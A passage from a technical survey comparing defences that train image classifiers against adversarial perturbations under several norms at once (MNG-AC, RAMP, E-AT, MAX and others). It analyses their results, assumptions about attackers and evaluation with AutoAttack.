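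TRADES, mentioned earlier, is also a pairing method that classifies clean images, and its attack searches directly for the perturbation that makes the clean and attacked outputs differ most. In *S2O*'s CIFAR-10 tests, a ResNet-18 kept 48.6% accuracy under l∞ AutoAttack when trained with TRADES, against 47.1% with ordinary adversarial training. Pairing can therefore improve accuracy under a strong attack, though the gain is small.

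### A consistency loss and a noise generator

Madaan and colleagues brought pairing to several norms in 2021. They combined it with SAT and compared three versions of each image: the clean one, the attacked one and one with added noise. If p_clean, p_adv and p_aug are the predicted probabilities for the three and M is their mean, the consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{ac}}=\frac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{aug}}\,\|\,M)\Big)$$

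KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss is zero when the three predictions agree and cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.10. Training minimises the classification loss on the attacked image plus β times this term.

Each batch uses only one norm, so the loss pulls the predictions for the l1- and l∞-perturbed versions of an image towards the clean image's prediction in different batches, and never compares the two directly.

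The noise comes from a second network, the generator, which receives the clean image and random numbers. Projection keeps the noisy image within the ball of the norm drawn for that batch. The generator learns to produce noise that is useful for training, through three updates per batch:

1. Make a temporary copy of the classifier and train it for one step on the noisy images.
2. Update the generator so that this copy would have a lower loss on the attacked images.
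3. Return to the original classifier, generate new noisy images and update the classifier with the full loss.

The second update trains the generator to produce noise that prepares the classifier for an attack it has not trained on in that step. Because the norm changes from batch to batch, the noise has to help against attacks under all the norms.

The full method is called MNG-AC, short for meta noise generator with adversarial consistency. The table shows what each part adds to SAT, with MSD for comparison. In the second row, plain random noise replaces the generator.

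| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | Average | Union | Hours | SVHN clean | Average | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 86.6% | 54.6% | 35.0% | 5.5 | 92.3% | 51.0% | 26.2% | 7.6 |
| SAT, consistency loss, random noise | 80.3% | 55.4% | 40.6% | 6.8 | 92.2% | 53.5% | 31.1% | 8.7 |
| MNG-AC | 81.7% | 57.2% | 41.4% | 8.4 | 92.6% | 57.4% | 34.2% | 11.9 |
| MSD | 82.7% | 53.6% | 42.7% | 16.7 | 81.8% | 44.0% | 34.1% | 23.7 |

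The consistency loss provides most of the gain in union accuracy, 5.6 of the 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 of the 8.0 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it also lowers clean accuracy by 6.3 points, and the generator restores 1.4 of them. MNG-AC takes half as long as MSD and has a much higher average accuracy. Its union accuracy is 1.3 points lower on CIFAR-10 and about the same on SVHN.

MNG-AC did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where its union accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 29.8% for MAX. Training on l∞ alone reached 29.4% in a third of the time (4.3 hours against 13.2). The l1 and l2 radii were small enough that the l∞-trained network already resisted those attacks better than l∞ attacks, so training on more norms could do little to raise union accuracy. MNG-AC still had the highest average accuracy, at 39.1%.

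Madaan and colleagues used AutoAttack for l∞ and l2 but SLIDE and two other attacks for l1, so the l1 accuracies may be too high. On CIFAR-10, MNG-AC's union accuracy equals its l∞ accuracy, so essentially every image misclassified under the l1 attacks was also misclassified under the l∞ attacks. A stronger l1 attack could succeed on other images and lower the union accuracy.

### RAMP's pairing loss

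Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, pair the two attacked versions directly. They had found that fine-tuning an l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network on l1 attacks for a single epoch destroyed much of its l∞ robustness, and that an epoch of E-AT also did considerable damage. RAMP tries to preserve the network's predictions under the norm it already resists while training it to resist the other. After one epoch, RAMP preserved 14% more union robustness than E-AT and 28% more than l1 fine-tuning, measured on the training images.

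The method first selects two norms, which Jiang and Singh call the key tradeoff pair. They choose the two norms whose balls have the largest volumes, reasoning that a larger ball gives the attacker more room to search. They report that this selects l∞ and l1 at the usual CIFAR-10 radii.

The rule would instead select l∞ and l2 under the standard volume formulas. In 3,072 dimensions, a cube with the same volume as the l∞ ball has sides of 0.063, compared with 0.037 for the l2 ball and 0.021 for the l1 ball. The convex-hull argument behind E-AT is a better reason to use l1 and l∞.

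Let q be the norm that the network already resists and r the other one. For an l∞-trained network, q is l∞ and r is l1. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Attack every image in the batch under both norms with APGD.
2. Compute the predicted probabilities p^q and p^r for the two attacked versions.
3. Select the images that the network still classifies correctly under the attack in norm q.
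4. On those images, penalise the KL divergence between p^q and p^r.
5. Add this penalty to the loss on the worse of the two versions of every image, and update the weights.

With N images in the batch, of which the n_c images in the set C pass the third step, the losses are

$$L_{\text{KL}}=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j}p^{q}_{ij}\,\ln\frac{p^{q}_{ij}}{p^{r}_{ij}}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{max}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{s\in\{q,r\}}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^{s}),y_i\big)$$

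$$L=L_{\text{max}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

where j runs over the classes and δ_i^s is the perturbation that the attack in norm s finds for image i. L_max is the MAX loss with two norms instead of three. RAMP also has a second component, gradient projection, which mixes in updates from ordinary training on clean images when a network trains from scratch.

### A three-class example

Suppose a batch contains one image, whose correct class is the first of three. The network predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) under the l∞ attack and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) under the l1 attack, so it withstands the first attack but not the second. The pairing term is

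$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}=0.4159-0.1532-0.0693=0.1934$$

The cross-entropy losses are −ln 0.6 = 0.511 under l∞ and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 under l1, so L_max is 1.204. With λ = 0.5, the total is 1.204 + 0.097 = 1.301. If the l∞ attack had also caused a misclassification, the third step would have excluded the image and the loss would have been L_max alone. Without this filter, the pairing term could pull the l1 prediction towards a wrong answer.

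With respect to the l1 logits, the gradient of L_max is (−0.7, 0.5, 0.2) and the gradient of the pairing term, before weighting, is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Descending either gradient raises the score of the correct class, but the pairing term's gradient becomes zero once the l1 prediction matches the l∞ prediction.

The pairing term's gradient with respect to the l∞ logits is (0.30, −0.21, −0.09), so gradient descent lowers the score of the correct class. L_max does not counteract this, because it uses only the l1 version of this image. Training therefore brings the two predictions closer together partly by reducing the network's confidence under l∞. Training code could prevent this by treating p^q as a constant, but the published formula and pseudocode do not do so.

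### How RAMP differs from the 2018 method

RAMP avoids the features of adversarial logit pairing that critics identified. During fine-tuning, its classification loss uses only attacked images, and the attacks are untargeted, so any error counts as a success. Its pairing term compares two attacked versions of an image, so agreement with the clean prediction is not enough to satisfy it. The term also compares probabilities, which don't change when every logit shifts by the same amount, whereas the 2018 penalty would count that shift as a difference.

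Jiang and Singh also used a stronger test, AutoAttack, under all three norms. It includes an attack that needs no gradients, so a bumpy loss surface that stops a 10-step PGD attack is much less likely to stop it. RAMP's worst-case loss would give some robustness even if the pairing term did nothing, so the relevant question is how much pairing adds.

### Fine-tuning results

Jiang and Singh fine-tuned l∞-trained networks with RAMP and E-AT, using one epoch on ImageNet. Each cell gives E-AT's accuracy first and RAMP's second.

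| Network | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.6% / 90.6% | 54.4% / 54.7% | 76.7% / 74.6% | 58.0% / 57.9% | 51.6% / 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.3% / 89.2% | 51.8% / 55.9% | 74.6% / 74.7% | 53.3% / 55.7% | 47.9% / 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 85.3% / 84.3% | 46.5% / 47.0% | 68.3% / 67.7% | 45.3% / 46.5% | 41.6% / 43.3% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 68.4% / 66.0% | 38.1% / 35.7% | 51.8% / 50.2% | 23.8% / 30.0% | 23.4% / 29.1% |
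| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.2% / 55.6% | 26.9% / 25.1% | 39.5% / 38.3% | 18.8% / 22.4% | 17.8% / 20.9% |

RAMP has the higher union accuracy on every network. On the WideResNet-70-16, its union accuracy is 1.7 points higher, although its l1 and l∞ accuracies barely change. The gap between union accuracy and the lowest single-norm accuracy shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.4, so images classified correctly under one attack are more often classified correctly under the others, which is the effect pairing should have.

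The ImageNet gains have a different source. On XCiT-S, l1 accuracy rises by 6.2 points while l∞ accuracy falls by 2.4, so RAMP preserves less l∞ robustness than E-AT, although it was designed to preserve more. Union accuracy still improves because accuracy is much lower under l1 than under l∞. Clean accuracy falls by 2.4 points on XCiT-S and 2.6 on ResNet-50. The size of the gains also depends on the baseline, since Croce and Hein reported higher union accuracy for E-AT on both networks.

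The table does not support Jiang and Singh's claim that RAMP's advantage grows with network size. The gain is 1.7 points on both the ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16, and it is largest on the WideResNet-28-10, which is between them in size.

An epoch of RAMP takes about twice as long as one of E-AT, because RAMP runs two attacks on each image and E-AT runs one. On the WideResNet-70-16, for example, an epoch takes 7,258 seconds with RAMP, 3,486 with E-AT and 10,330 with MAX, which runs three attacks. Comparing RAMP with E-AT after equal numbers of epochs therefore favours RAMP.

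In longer runs on a ResNet-18, RAMP reached higher union accuracy than E-AT at similar computation. Five epochs of RAMP gave 43.6%, while ten epochs of E-AT, which take about as long, gave 42.8%. Seven epochs of RAMP gave 43.8%, and fifteen of E-AT gave 43.2%. RAMP's clean accuracy was lower, however, by 2.3 points in the first comparison and 2.5 in the second.

### How much the pairing term adds

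Comparisons with E-AT do not isolate the pairing term, because RAMP also replaces random sampling with a worst-case loss. MAX is a closer comparison, though it also uses l2 attacks. Three epochs of fine-tuning gave the l∞-trained ResNet-18 a union accuracy of 42.9% with RAMP at λ = 0.5 and 43.1% at λ = 1.5, compared with 42.2% with MAX in Croce and Hein's experiment. RAMP's results varied by about 0.2 points over five runs and those of MAX by 0.6, so the gain is small, and the two methods' figures come from different code.

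The gain disappears with other starting networks. RAMP reached 41.5% from the l1-trained ResNet-18, the same as MAX in Croce and Hein's tests, and 39.4% from the l2-trained one, compared with 40.0% for MAX. Jiang and Singh still set q to l∞ for the l2-trained network, although it had little l∞ robustness to preserve.

A larger λ makes the two predictions agree more closely but lowers clean accuracy. When Jiang and Singh raised λ from 0.5 to 1.5, union accuracy rose by 0.2 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.4, from 81.5% to 81.1%. They tried values from 0.1 to 5 for fine-tuning and chose 0.5 as a compromise. Their list of values does not include λ = 0, which would have shown directly what the worst-case loss achieves without pairing.

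The exact form of the penalty has little effect on accuracy. With λ = 1.5, the KL divergence gave 43.1% union accuracy and 80.9% clean accuracy. The squared difference between the probabilities gave 43.5% and 80.4%, and a penalty based on the angle between the two probability vectors gave 42.9% and 81.6%. These small differences do not establish which penalty is best, because each may have its own best λ.

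### Adding a weight-correlation penalty to RAMP

*S2O*, published in March 2026, combines RAMP with a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. It treats the trained weights as random variables and derives an upper bound on the error under attack. This bound is tighter when the weights are less correlated, but it covers only l2 perturbations, so it gives no specific reason to expect better robustness to several norms at once.

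Measuring the correlations among all the weights would take far too much memory, so *S2O* estimates them from the activations that enter the last layer. It averages the product of each pair of activations, inverts the resulting matrix and rescales it so that every diagonal entry is 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries. The diagonal is fixed, so training can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the other entries, which represent correlations. The method adds one penalty for clean images and one for attacked images.

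The experiments with RAMP used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two unusual sets of radii. With the l∞ radius reduced to 2/255, the penalty raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% and clean accuracy from 86.3% to 87.1%. With the l2 radius raised to 1.5 instead, union accuracy rose from 37.1% to 37.5% and clean accuracy from 74.4% to 74.9%. The RAMP figures are identical to those Jiang and Singh published, and the comparison does not include the spread over repeated runs. In their own repeated runs at the usual radii, RAMP's union accuracy varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the second gain in particular could be chance.

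## What each method assumes about the attacker

AVG, SAT, MAX, MSD, E-AT and RAMP all train against an attacker who knows the network's weights and looks for the most harmful perturbation that a norm allows. They differ in how this attacker chooses the norm. The disagreement over which method is best is therefore partly about which attacker the classifier will face.

### How the attacker chooses the norm

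The table separates the attacker implied by each training loss from what the method's authors claim.

| Method | Attacker implied by the training loss | What the authors claim |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | Draws a norm with equal probabilities, whatever the image | Lower average error over the norms |
| SAT | Same as AVG | Training can cover all the norms without using them all at once |
| MAX | Tries every norm on each image and keeps the worst | Lower error against exactly this attacker |
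| MSD | Same as MAX, but can switch norms during the search | Robustness to the union of the three balls |
| E-AT | Draws l1 or l∞, favouring the one that succeeds more often, whatever the image | Robustness under all three norms, if the l2 radius is small enough |
| RAMP | Tries two norms on each image and keeps the worse | Robustness under all three norms, and better resistance to unseen attacks and image corruptions |

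The robustness claims for E-AT and RAMP cover more norms than their training losses do. E-AT relies on the convex-hull argument to cover l2, and RAMP assumes that two norms account for most of the conflict.

An attacker might know which norm the classifier resists least and use it on every image. This attacker falls between one who draws a norm at random and one who chooses the norm for each image. Croce and Hein's results for ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 allow a comparison of all three. These networks are least resistant to l∞ attacks.

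| Attacker | SAT | E-AT | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws one of three norms at random | 54.2% | 54.2% | 53.4% |
| Always uses l∞ | 40.7% | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| Uses the worst norm for each image | 40.4% | 42.4% | 44.0% |

The methods are practically tied against the random attacker, since repeated runs vary by 0.4 to 0.8 points. MAX leads SAT by 3.6 points against the attacker who chooses the norm for each image, and it already leads when the attacker always uses l∞. Choosing the norm for each image instead of always using l∞ lowers accuracy by only another 0.3 points for SAT and 1.7 for MAX. At these radii, knowing the weakest norm helps the attacker much more than adapting the norm to each image.

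### When the radii change

Each method also requires the radii in advance. Jiang and Singh trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying one radius at a time. The methods differed most when the l2 radius increased from 0.5 to 1.5. The last column gives union accuracy after fine-tuning a robust network instead of training one from scratch.

| Method, with an l2 radius of 1.5 | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union | Union, fine-tuned |
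|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% | 31.5% |
| MAX | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% | 36.6% |
| RAMP | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% | 36.9% |

E-AT's union accuracy equals its l2 accuracy, so the norm it leaves out of training is now its weak point. But Croce and Hein recommend leaving out l2 only when the convex hull of the other two balls contains the l2 ball. An l2 radius of 1.5 doesn't meet this condition, because it is far above the limit of about 0.62.

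The three methods also differed in whether their training used the new l2 radius. MAX trained on l2 attacks at that radius, and RAMP switched its pair of norms to l2 and l∞. E-AT never uses the l2 radius, so its training stayed the same. Its 25.5% measures robustness to an attacker who exceeds the radius the defender planned for, while the other two figures measure what a defender can achieve after learning the new radius. MAX gains 10.1 points over E-AT, and RAMP adds only 1.5 more, so most of the difference comes from training on l2 attacks. That training also reduces clean accuracy, which is about 9 points lower for both methods than for E-AT.

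RAMP kept 51.1% accuracy under l1 although its new pair leaves out l1. The larger l2 ball may partly explain this, because it contains many of the moderately spread l1 perturbations, though not the most concentrated ones. An l1 perturbation of size 12 spread evenly over k values has an l2 length of 12/√k, which is at most 1.5 when k is at least 64.

Because the l2 radius does not affect E-AT's training, its results at several l2 radii show how gradually it fails:

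| l2 radius | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT, l2 accuracy | 75.6% | 57.6% | 47.3% | 25.5% |
| E-AT, union accuracy | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.3% | 25.5% |

The hull no longer contains the l2 ball of radius 0.75 or 1.0, yet union accuracy barely changes. At those radii the network still resists l2 attacks better than l∞ attacks, so l∞ attacks determine nearly all of the union accuracy. E-AT's condition is therefore conservative for these networks, since violating it does not reduce union accuracy until l2 attacks become the ones the network resists least, at a radius somewhere between 1.0 and 1.5.

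A defender who knows that the condition fails can enlarge the training radii until the hull is big enough. Croce and Hein did this on MNIST, where the hull falls short of the l2 test radius of 2. E-AT from scratch reached a union accuracy of 50.6% there, compared with 53.9% for SAT. They then fine-tuned an l2-trained network for five epochs with E-AT at larger radii (0.33 for l∞ and 14 for l1), which extend the hull to about 2.16. Union accuracy rose to 56.2%. But training from scratch gave a worse result at the larger radii than at the original ones.

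The same remedy looks impractical for an l2 radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Scaling both training radii equally would require radii of about 29 for l1 and 20/255 for l∞. Jiang and Singh found that raising the l∞ radius to 16/255 already reduced union accuracy to 18.7% for E-AT and 25.0% for RAMP, even though both methods trained at that radius. Clean accuracy fell to 69.4% and 65.0%, respectively. Knowing the attacker's radius in advance helps much less when it is this large.

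Jiang and Singh also changed the l1 and l∞ radii. RAMP had a higher union accuracy than E-AT in every case. Apart from the test at an l2 radius of 1.5, its lead was 3.2 to 6.3 points when training from scratch and 1.3 to 3.3 points after fine-tuning. The from-scratch leads may be too large, because Jiang and Singh's version of E-AT seems to be about two points weaker than the original. It scored 40.5% in their test with an l2 radius of 0.25, while Croce and Hein reported 42.4% at the harder radius of 0.5, with the same training radii for l1 and l∞.

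### Attackers who mix two perturbation types

Union accuracy allows the attacker only one perturbation type per image. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who splits the budget between two types and applies both to the same image. They call this an affine attack. If S₁ and S₂ are the two sets of allowed perturbations, the attacker may use

$$S_{\text{affine}}=\{\,r_1+r_2:\; r_1\in\beta S_1,\; r_2\in(1-\beta)S_2,\; 0\le\beta\le 1\,\}$$

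where βS₁ is the first set with its budget reduced to the fraction β. With the usual CIFAR-10 radii and β = 0.25, for example, the attacker can change every value by 2/255 and spend a further l1 budget of 9.

When S₁ and S₂ are the l∞ and l1 balls, the affine set is their convex hull, so an affine attack also tests the assumption behind E-AT.

For a linear classifier, mixing two norms adds nothing, by the same averaging argument that supports E-AT. In the earlier example with weights (3, 1, 1), the l∞ gain is 2.5 and the l1 gain is 3, so the mixed attack raises the loss by

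$$2.5\,\beta+3\,(1-\beta)$$

This cannot exceed 3. An even split gives 2.75, and the attacker does best by using only the l1 perturbation. The argument also holds for any network that is linear within the two balls around an image.

It does not hold for rotations and shifts, because a small rotation can do as much damage as a large one. In Tramèr and Boneh's simplified model, rotating or shifting an image swaps its most informative value with one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49. If the classifier's score must fall by 1.1 to change the label, and the full l∞ attack and the best swap each lower it by 1, neither attack succeeds alone. But if the best swap is with the nearest position, it uses only 2/49 of the rotation budget. The attacker can then use the other 47/49 for l∞ noise, which lowers the score by a further 0.96, for a total of 1.96, well above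 the 1.1 needed.

To test this on real images, Tramèr and Boneh attacked networks that they had trained with MAX on the two types in question. For l∞ with l1, their attack updated the two perturbations alternately. For l∞ with rotation, it drew random rotations and shifts within the reduced limits, ran an l∞ attack with the remaining budget on each, and kept the most harmful result. The full limits were 30 degrees and 3 pixels. Tramèr and Boneh report these accuracies:

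| Dataset and perturbation types | One type per image | Mixed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ and l1 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 points |
| MNIST, l∞ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 points |

Adding rotation to l∞ noise lowers accuracy far more than adding l1 noise does, as the linear analysis predicts. But mixing l1 and l∞ noise still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points (31 of 1,000 test images), while a truly linear classifier would have lost nothing. That drop is larger than the 1.7 points by which MAX beat AVG in the same experiments. Tramèr and Boneh's conclusion that mixing norms is no stronger than choosing between them is therefore slightly overstated. They also tried only one way of mixing l1 and l∞, and a better search might lower accuracy further.

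Tramèr and Boneh also constructed an artificial task in which an attacker who mixes two norms defeats every classifier. Each input has one strong value, which equals the label (+1 or −1) about 98% of the time, and many weak values that lean slightly towards the label. The l∞ attacker can make all the weak values misleading but can hardly affect the strong one. The l1 attacker can reverse the strong value but then has too little budget left to shift the weak ones much. A suitable non-linear classifier therefore keeps at least 65% accuracy against an attacker who must choose one norm.

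An affine attacker needs two thirds of the l∞ budget to remove the weak values' correlation with the label, and uses the remaining third of the l1 budget to set the strong value to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing. A classifier can therefore resist attacks in each of two norms without resisting attacks in their convex hull. How well E-AT's assumption holds depends on how close to linear a trained network is around real images.

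### Attacks that none of the methods trained on

Real attackers need not respect any of these norms. Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with eight other attacks, three of which change a limited part of the image:

- any 18 pixels
- a patch of 5 by 5 pixels
- a frame one pixel wide

The other five attacks optimise fog, snow, Gabor noise (striped textures), elastic distortion or JPEG compression to cause errors. Many of these changes are far larger than the training perturbations. For example, a patch can change 75 colour values by their full range, which gives an l1 size of 75, when the training limit was 12.

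Jiang and Singh later ran a similar test with six attacks on the same type of network. Both groups also measured accuracy on common corruptions, such as blur and noise, which involve no attacker. In the table, "union" is the share of images classified correctly under every unseen attack, and "corruptions" is the average accuracy over five levels of severity.

| Training | Croce and Hein: union | Croce and Hein: corruptions | Jiang and Singh: union | Jiang and Singh: corruptions |
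|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 2.0% | 72.6% | 19.1% | 73.4% |
| l2 only | 4.5% | 79.2% | 16.2% | 77.2% |
| l1 only | 8.6% | 75.0% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| AVG | 10.9% | 73.6% | – | – |
| SAT | 13.8% | 72.0% | – | – |
| MSD | 12.9% | 71.7% | – | – |
| MAX | 15.3% | 71.3% | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| E-AT | 15.9% | 71.3% | 21.9% | 71.5% |
| RAMP | – | – | 26.1% | 75.5% |

The two union columns measure different things. Jiang and Singh left out patches and frames, allowed 9 changed pixels instead of 18, halved the strength of the JPEG attack, and set the fog parameter to 12 instead of 128. The networks also came from separate training runs. RAMP's 26.1% should therefore be compared with the 21.9% that E-AT scored in Jiang and Singh's test, a gain of 4.2 points, rather than with Croce and Hein's 15.9% for E-AT.

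These choices also affect how the methods rank. The l∞-trained network has the lowest union accuracy of the adversarially trained networks in the first test, but in the second it has the highest of the three trained on one norm. In the first test it kept 7.3% accuracy when the attacker could change 18 pixels and 5.1% under the JPEG attack. In the second, with half the pixels and half the JPEG strength, it kept 55.5% and 33.4%. Croce and Hein chose the budgets of the fog, snow, Gabor, elastic and JPEG attacks to make the networks show different levels of robustness, so those budgets are not estimates of what real attackers do.

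In both tests, training on several norms still helped against unseen attacks. In Croce and Hein's test, E-AT nearly doubled the union accuracy of the best single-norm network. It also beat the 8.0% reached by a network trained on a learned measure of visual similarity, a method meant to generalise to unseen attacks. In Jiang and Singh's test, E-AT beat the best single-norm network by only 2.8 points. Even the best results leave about three quarters of the images vulnerable to at least one attack.

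Training for the worst norm does not reliably give the best protection against unseen attacks. MAX and MSD assume the same attacker, but in Croce and Hein's test MSD scored 2.4 points lower than MAX and 0.9 lower than SAT. MAX and E-AT differ by 0.6 points there, or six of the 1,000 test images, and they rank in the opposite order in the second test.

There is little evidence that training on several norms helps against common corruptions. In Croce and Hein's test, a network with no adversarial training scored 71.6%, about the same as MAX and E-AT, and the l2-trained network scored 79.2%. In the second test, RAMP beat MAX and E-AT by at least 4 points, but the l1- and l2-trained networks did better than RAMP. On a smaller ResNet-18, RAMP (74.3%) fell behind MAX (75.1%) and was only slightly ahead of E-AT (73.8%). RAMP still led against unseen attacks on the ResNet-18, with a union accuracy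 of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for MAX and 18.8% for E-AT.

### Evidence from real attacks

Jiang and Singh argue that training on several norms reflects real use, citing attacks on face recognition and on physical objects. These attacks show that adversarial examples matter outside the laboratory, but not how often attackers use each norm, whether they choose a norm separately for each image, or how large their changes are.

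Records of attacks on deployed classifiers could help with the choice of norm. An attacker who has a copy of the model, or who can query it many times, can try several norms on the same image and keep whichever works. Union accuracy fits that situation. An attacker who gets one attempt and no feedback may have to choose a norm beforehand. Useful records would therefore include the number of attempts per image and whether the type of change varied between them.

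Choosing realistic radii requires evidence about what people perceive as well as about attackers. Croce and Hein used an l2 radius of 2 on ImageNet partly because accuracy at that radius was still around 40%, which makes it easier to compare networks. Experiments could instead measure how large a change under each norm can be before people notice it or no longer recognise the object. The relevant limit depends on the application, because an attacker who only has to deceive an automatic filter may not care whether the change is visible.

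A more direct test would let skilled attackers change images however they like, provided that people still recognise the contents. Researchers could measure each successful perturbation under every norm. If most fell inside one of the three balls, union accuracy at the usual radii would be a reasonable measure. If many fell outside all three but were weighted averages of perturbations from different balls, tests would need to include affine attacks. If most were patches, rotations or other large changes, accuracy under l1, l2 and l∞ would be a poor measure of security in practice.

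## Whether the reported differences survive strong, equal testing

The main methods often differ by only a few percentage points of union accuracy, while testing with a weak attack can overstate a network's robustness by tens of points. A fair comparison needs attacks strong enough to find each network's weaknesses and training runs that differ only in the method. Few published comparisons meet both conditions.

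### Masked gradients on MNIST

The clearest errors come from the threshold filters that MNIST networks learn when they train against l∞ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh describe such a filter as

$$z=\max\big(0,\;\alpha\,(x-\varepsilon)\big)$$

where x is the value of a pixel, ε is the l∞ radius of 0.3 and α is a positive constant. Below 0.3, the filter's output and its derivative are both zero, so the gradient at a black pixel gives no sign that a larger change would have any effect. Raising the pixel to 1 gives an output of 0.7α. An l1 budget of 10 is enough to do this to ten pixels, but a gradient attack has no reason to choose them.

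Attacks that use only the predicted class can still find these changes. The Pointwise attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network misclassifies, then restores pixels to their original values as long as the prediction stays wrong. The Boundary Attack also starts from a misclassified image and moves it gradually towards the original. Maini and colleagues found that an l∞-trained MNIST network kept 61.8% accuracy under l1 PGD but 5.3% under the Pointwise attack. Under l2, it kept 68.8% against PGD and 18.2% against the Boundary Attack.

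Training can favor this kind of masking. Tramèr and Boneh found that the l∞-trained network had a lower training loss under gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks than networks trained on those attacks. AVG and MAX also train on l∞ attacks, and both learned the filters. Their low training losses under l1 and l2 therefore came partly from failed attacks, and only gradient-free attacks revealed their union accuracies of about 50%. Maini and colleagues similarly found that nearly all the networks in their search over training settings kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks, and that most of the later drop came from the Pointwise attack.

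Adding one gradient-free attack is not enough to establish whether the reported differences survive strong testing. Maini and colleagues' MAX network kept 61.2% accuracy under l1 PGD and 65.3% under the Pointwise attack, but only 52.6% when an image had to withstand every l1 attack to count as correct. PGD and Pointwise each succeeded on some images where the other failed.

### AutoAttack and its l1 version

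AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them:

- APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss
- APGD with a loss based on differences between logits
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class
- Square Attack, which changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error

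Square Attack needs the class scores but no gradients. The second loss guards against a simple form of masking, in which a network is so confident that its cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes. If the logits are 10, 4 and 2, with the correct class first, the gradient with respect to the first logit is about −0.003. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻²⁶, and rounding errors can then distort it. The second loss uses the ratio (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75, which does not change when all the logits grow by the same factor.

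AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a poorly chosen step size cannot weaken a test. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that when AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 published defences, accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

AutoAttack originally covered l∞ and l2. Croce and Hein added l1 in 2021, with l1-APGD as its main attack. This matters because earlier multi-norm studies had tested l1 least thoroughly, and a weak l1 test overstates the union accuracy of any method that neglects l1. In 2022, Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack on the MNIST networks that Maini and colleagues had released.

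| MNIST network | l1, original test | l1, AutoAttack | Union, original test | Union, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 39.2% | 22.5% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| MAX | 52.6% | 25.6% | 42.1% | 20.3% |
| MSD | 65.0% | 51.0% | 58.4% | 48.7% |

Under the stronger test, MAX's 7.2-point lead over AVG disappeared. MSD's lead over the better of the two grew from 16.3 to 27.6 points, which supports the original claim about MSD.

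The same retest included SAT networks that Croce and Hein trained themselves, which averaged 53.9%. SAT and AVG have the same expected gradient if they use the same attacks, so their rules for combining the norms are unlikely to explain the 33-point gap. The training itself is a likelier explanation, since Croce and Hein used 50 steps of l1-APGD, while Maini and colleagues used a simpler l1 attack. On MNIST, the training attack may matter more than the choice of method.

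### The common comparison on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with five methods, three times each, and measured training time on a V100 graphics processor. Jiang and Singh later trained with RAMP five times and compared their results with these. The last column assumes the 80 epochs that Croce and Hein used.

| Method | Union | l∞ | Seconds per epoch | Hours in total |
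|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 40.1 ± 0.8% | 40.8% | 479 | 10.6 |
| SAT | 40.4 ± 0.7% | 40.7% | 161 | 3.6 |
| E-AT | 42.4 ± 0.7% | 43.0% | 160 | 3.6 |
| MSD | 43.9 ± 0.8% | 44.9% | 306 | 6.8 |
| MAX | 44.0 ± 0.7% | 45.7% | 466 | 10.4 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 44.0 ± 0.2% | 45.5% | – | – |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 44.6 ± 0.6% | 46.0% | – | – |

With three runs per method and a spread of 0.7 points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.6 points. MAX's lead of 3.6 points over SAT is far too large to be chance, but its lead of 1.6 points over E-AT is borderline. MSD, MAX and RAMP are indistinguishable.

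The training conditions were not quite equal, however. SAT, E-AT and RAMP used APGD attacks, while AVG, MAX and MSD used ordinary PGD and, for l1, SLIDE. MAX and MSD might do better with APGD, and RAMP's small lead over MAX at λ = 5 could come from its training attack instead of logit pairing.

Two other differences put RAMP at a disadvantage. Jiang and Singh tested the last checkpoint with the full AutoAttack, while Croce and Hein tested the most robust checkpoint with only the two APGD attacks. But Jiang and Singh also tried six values of λ, which gave RAMP more chances of a high result.

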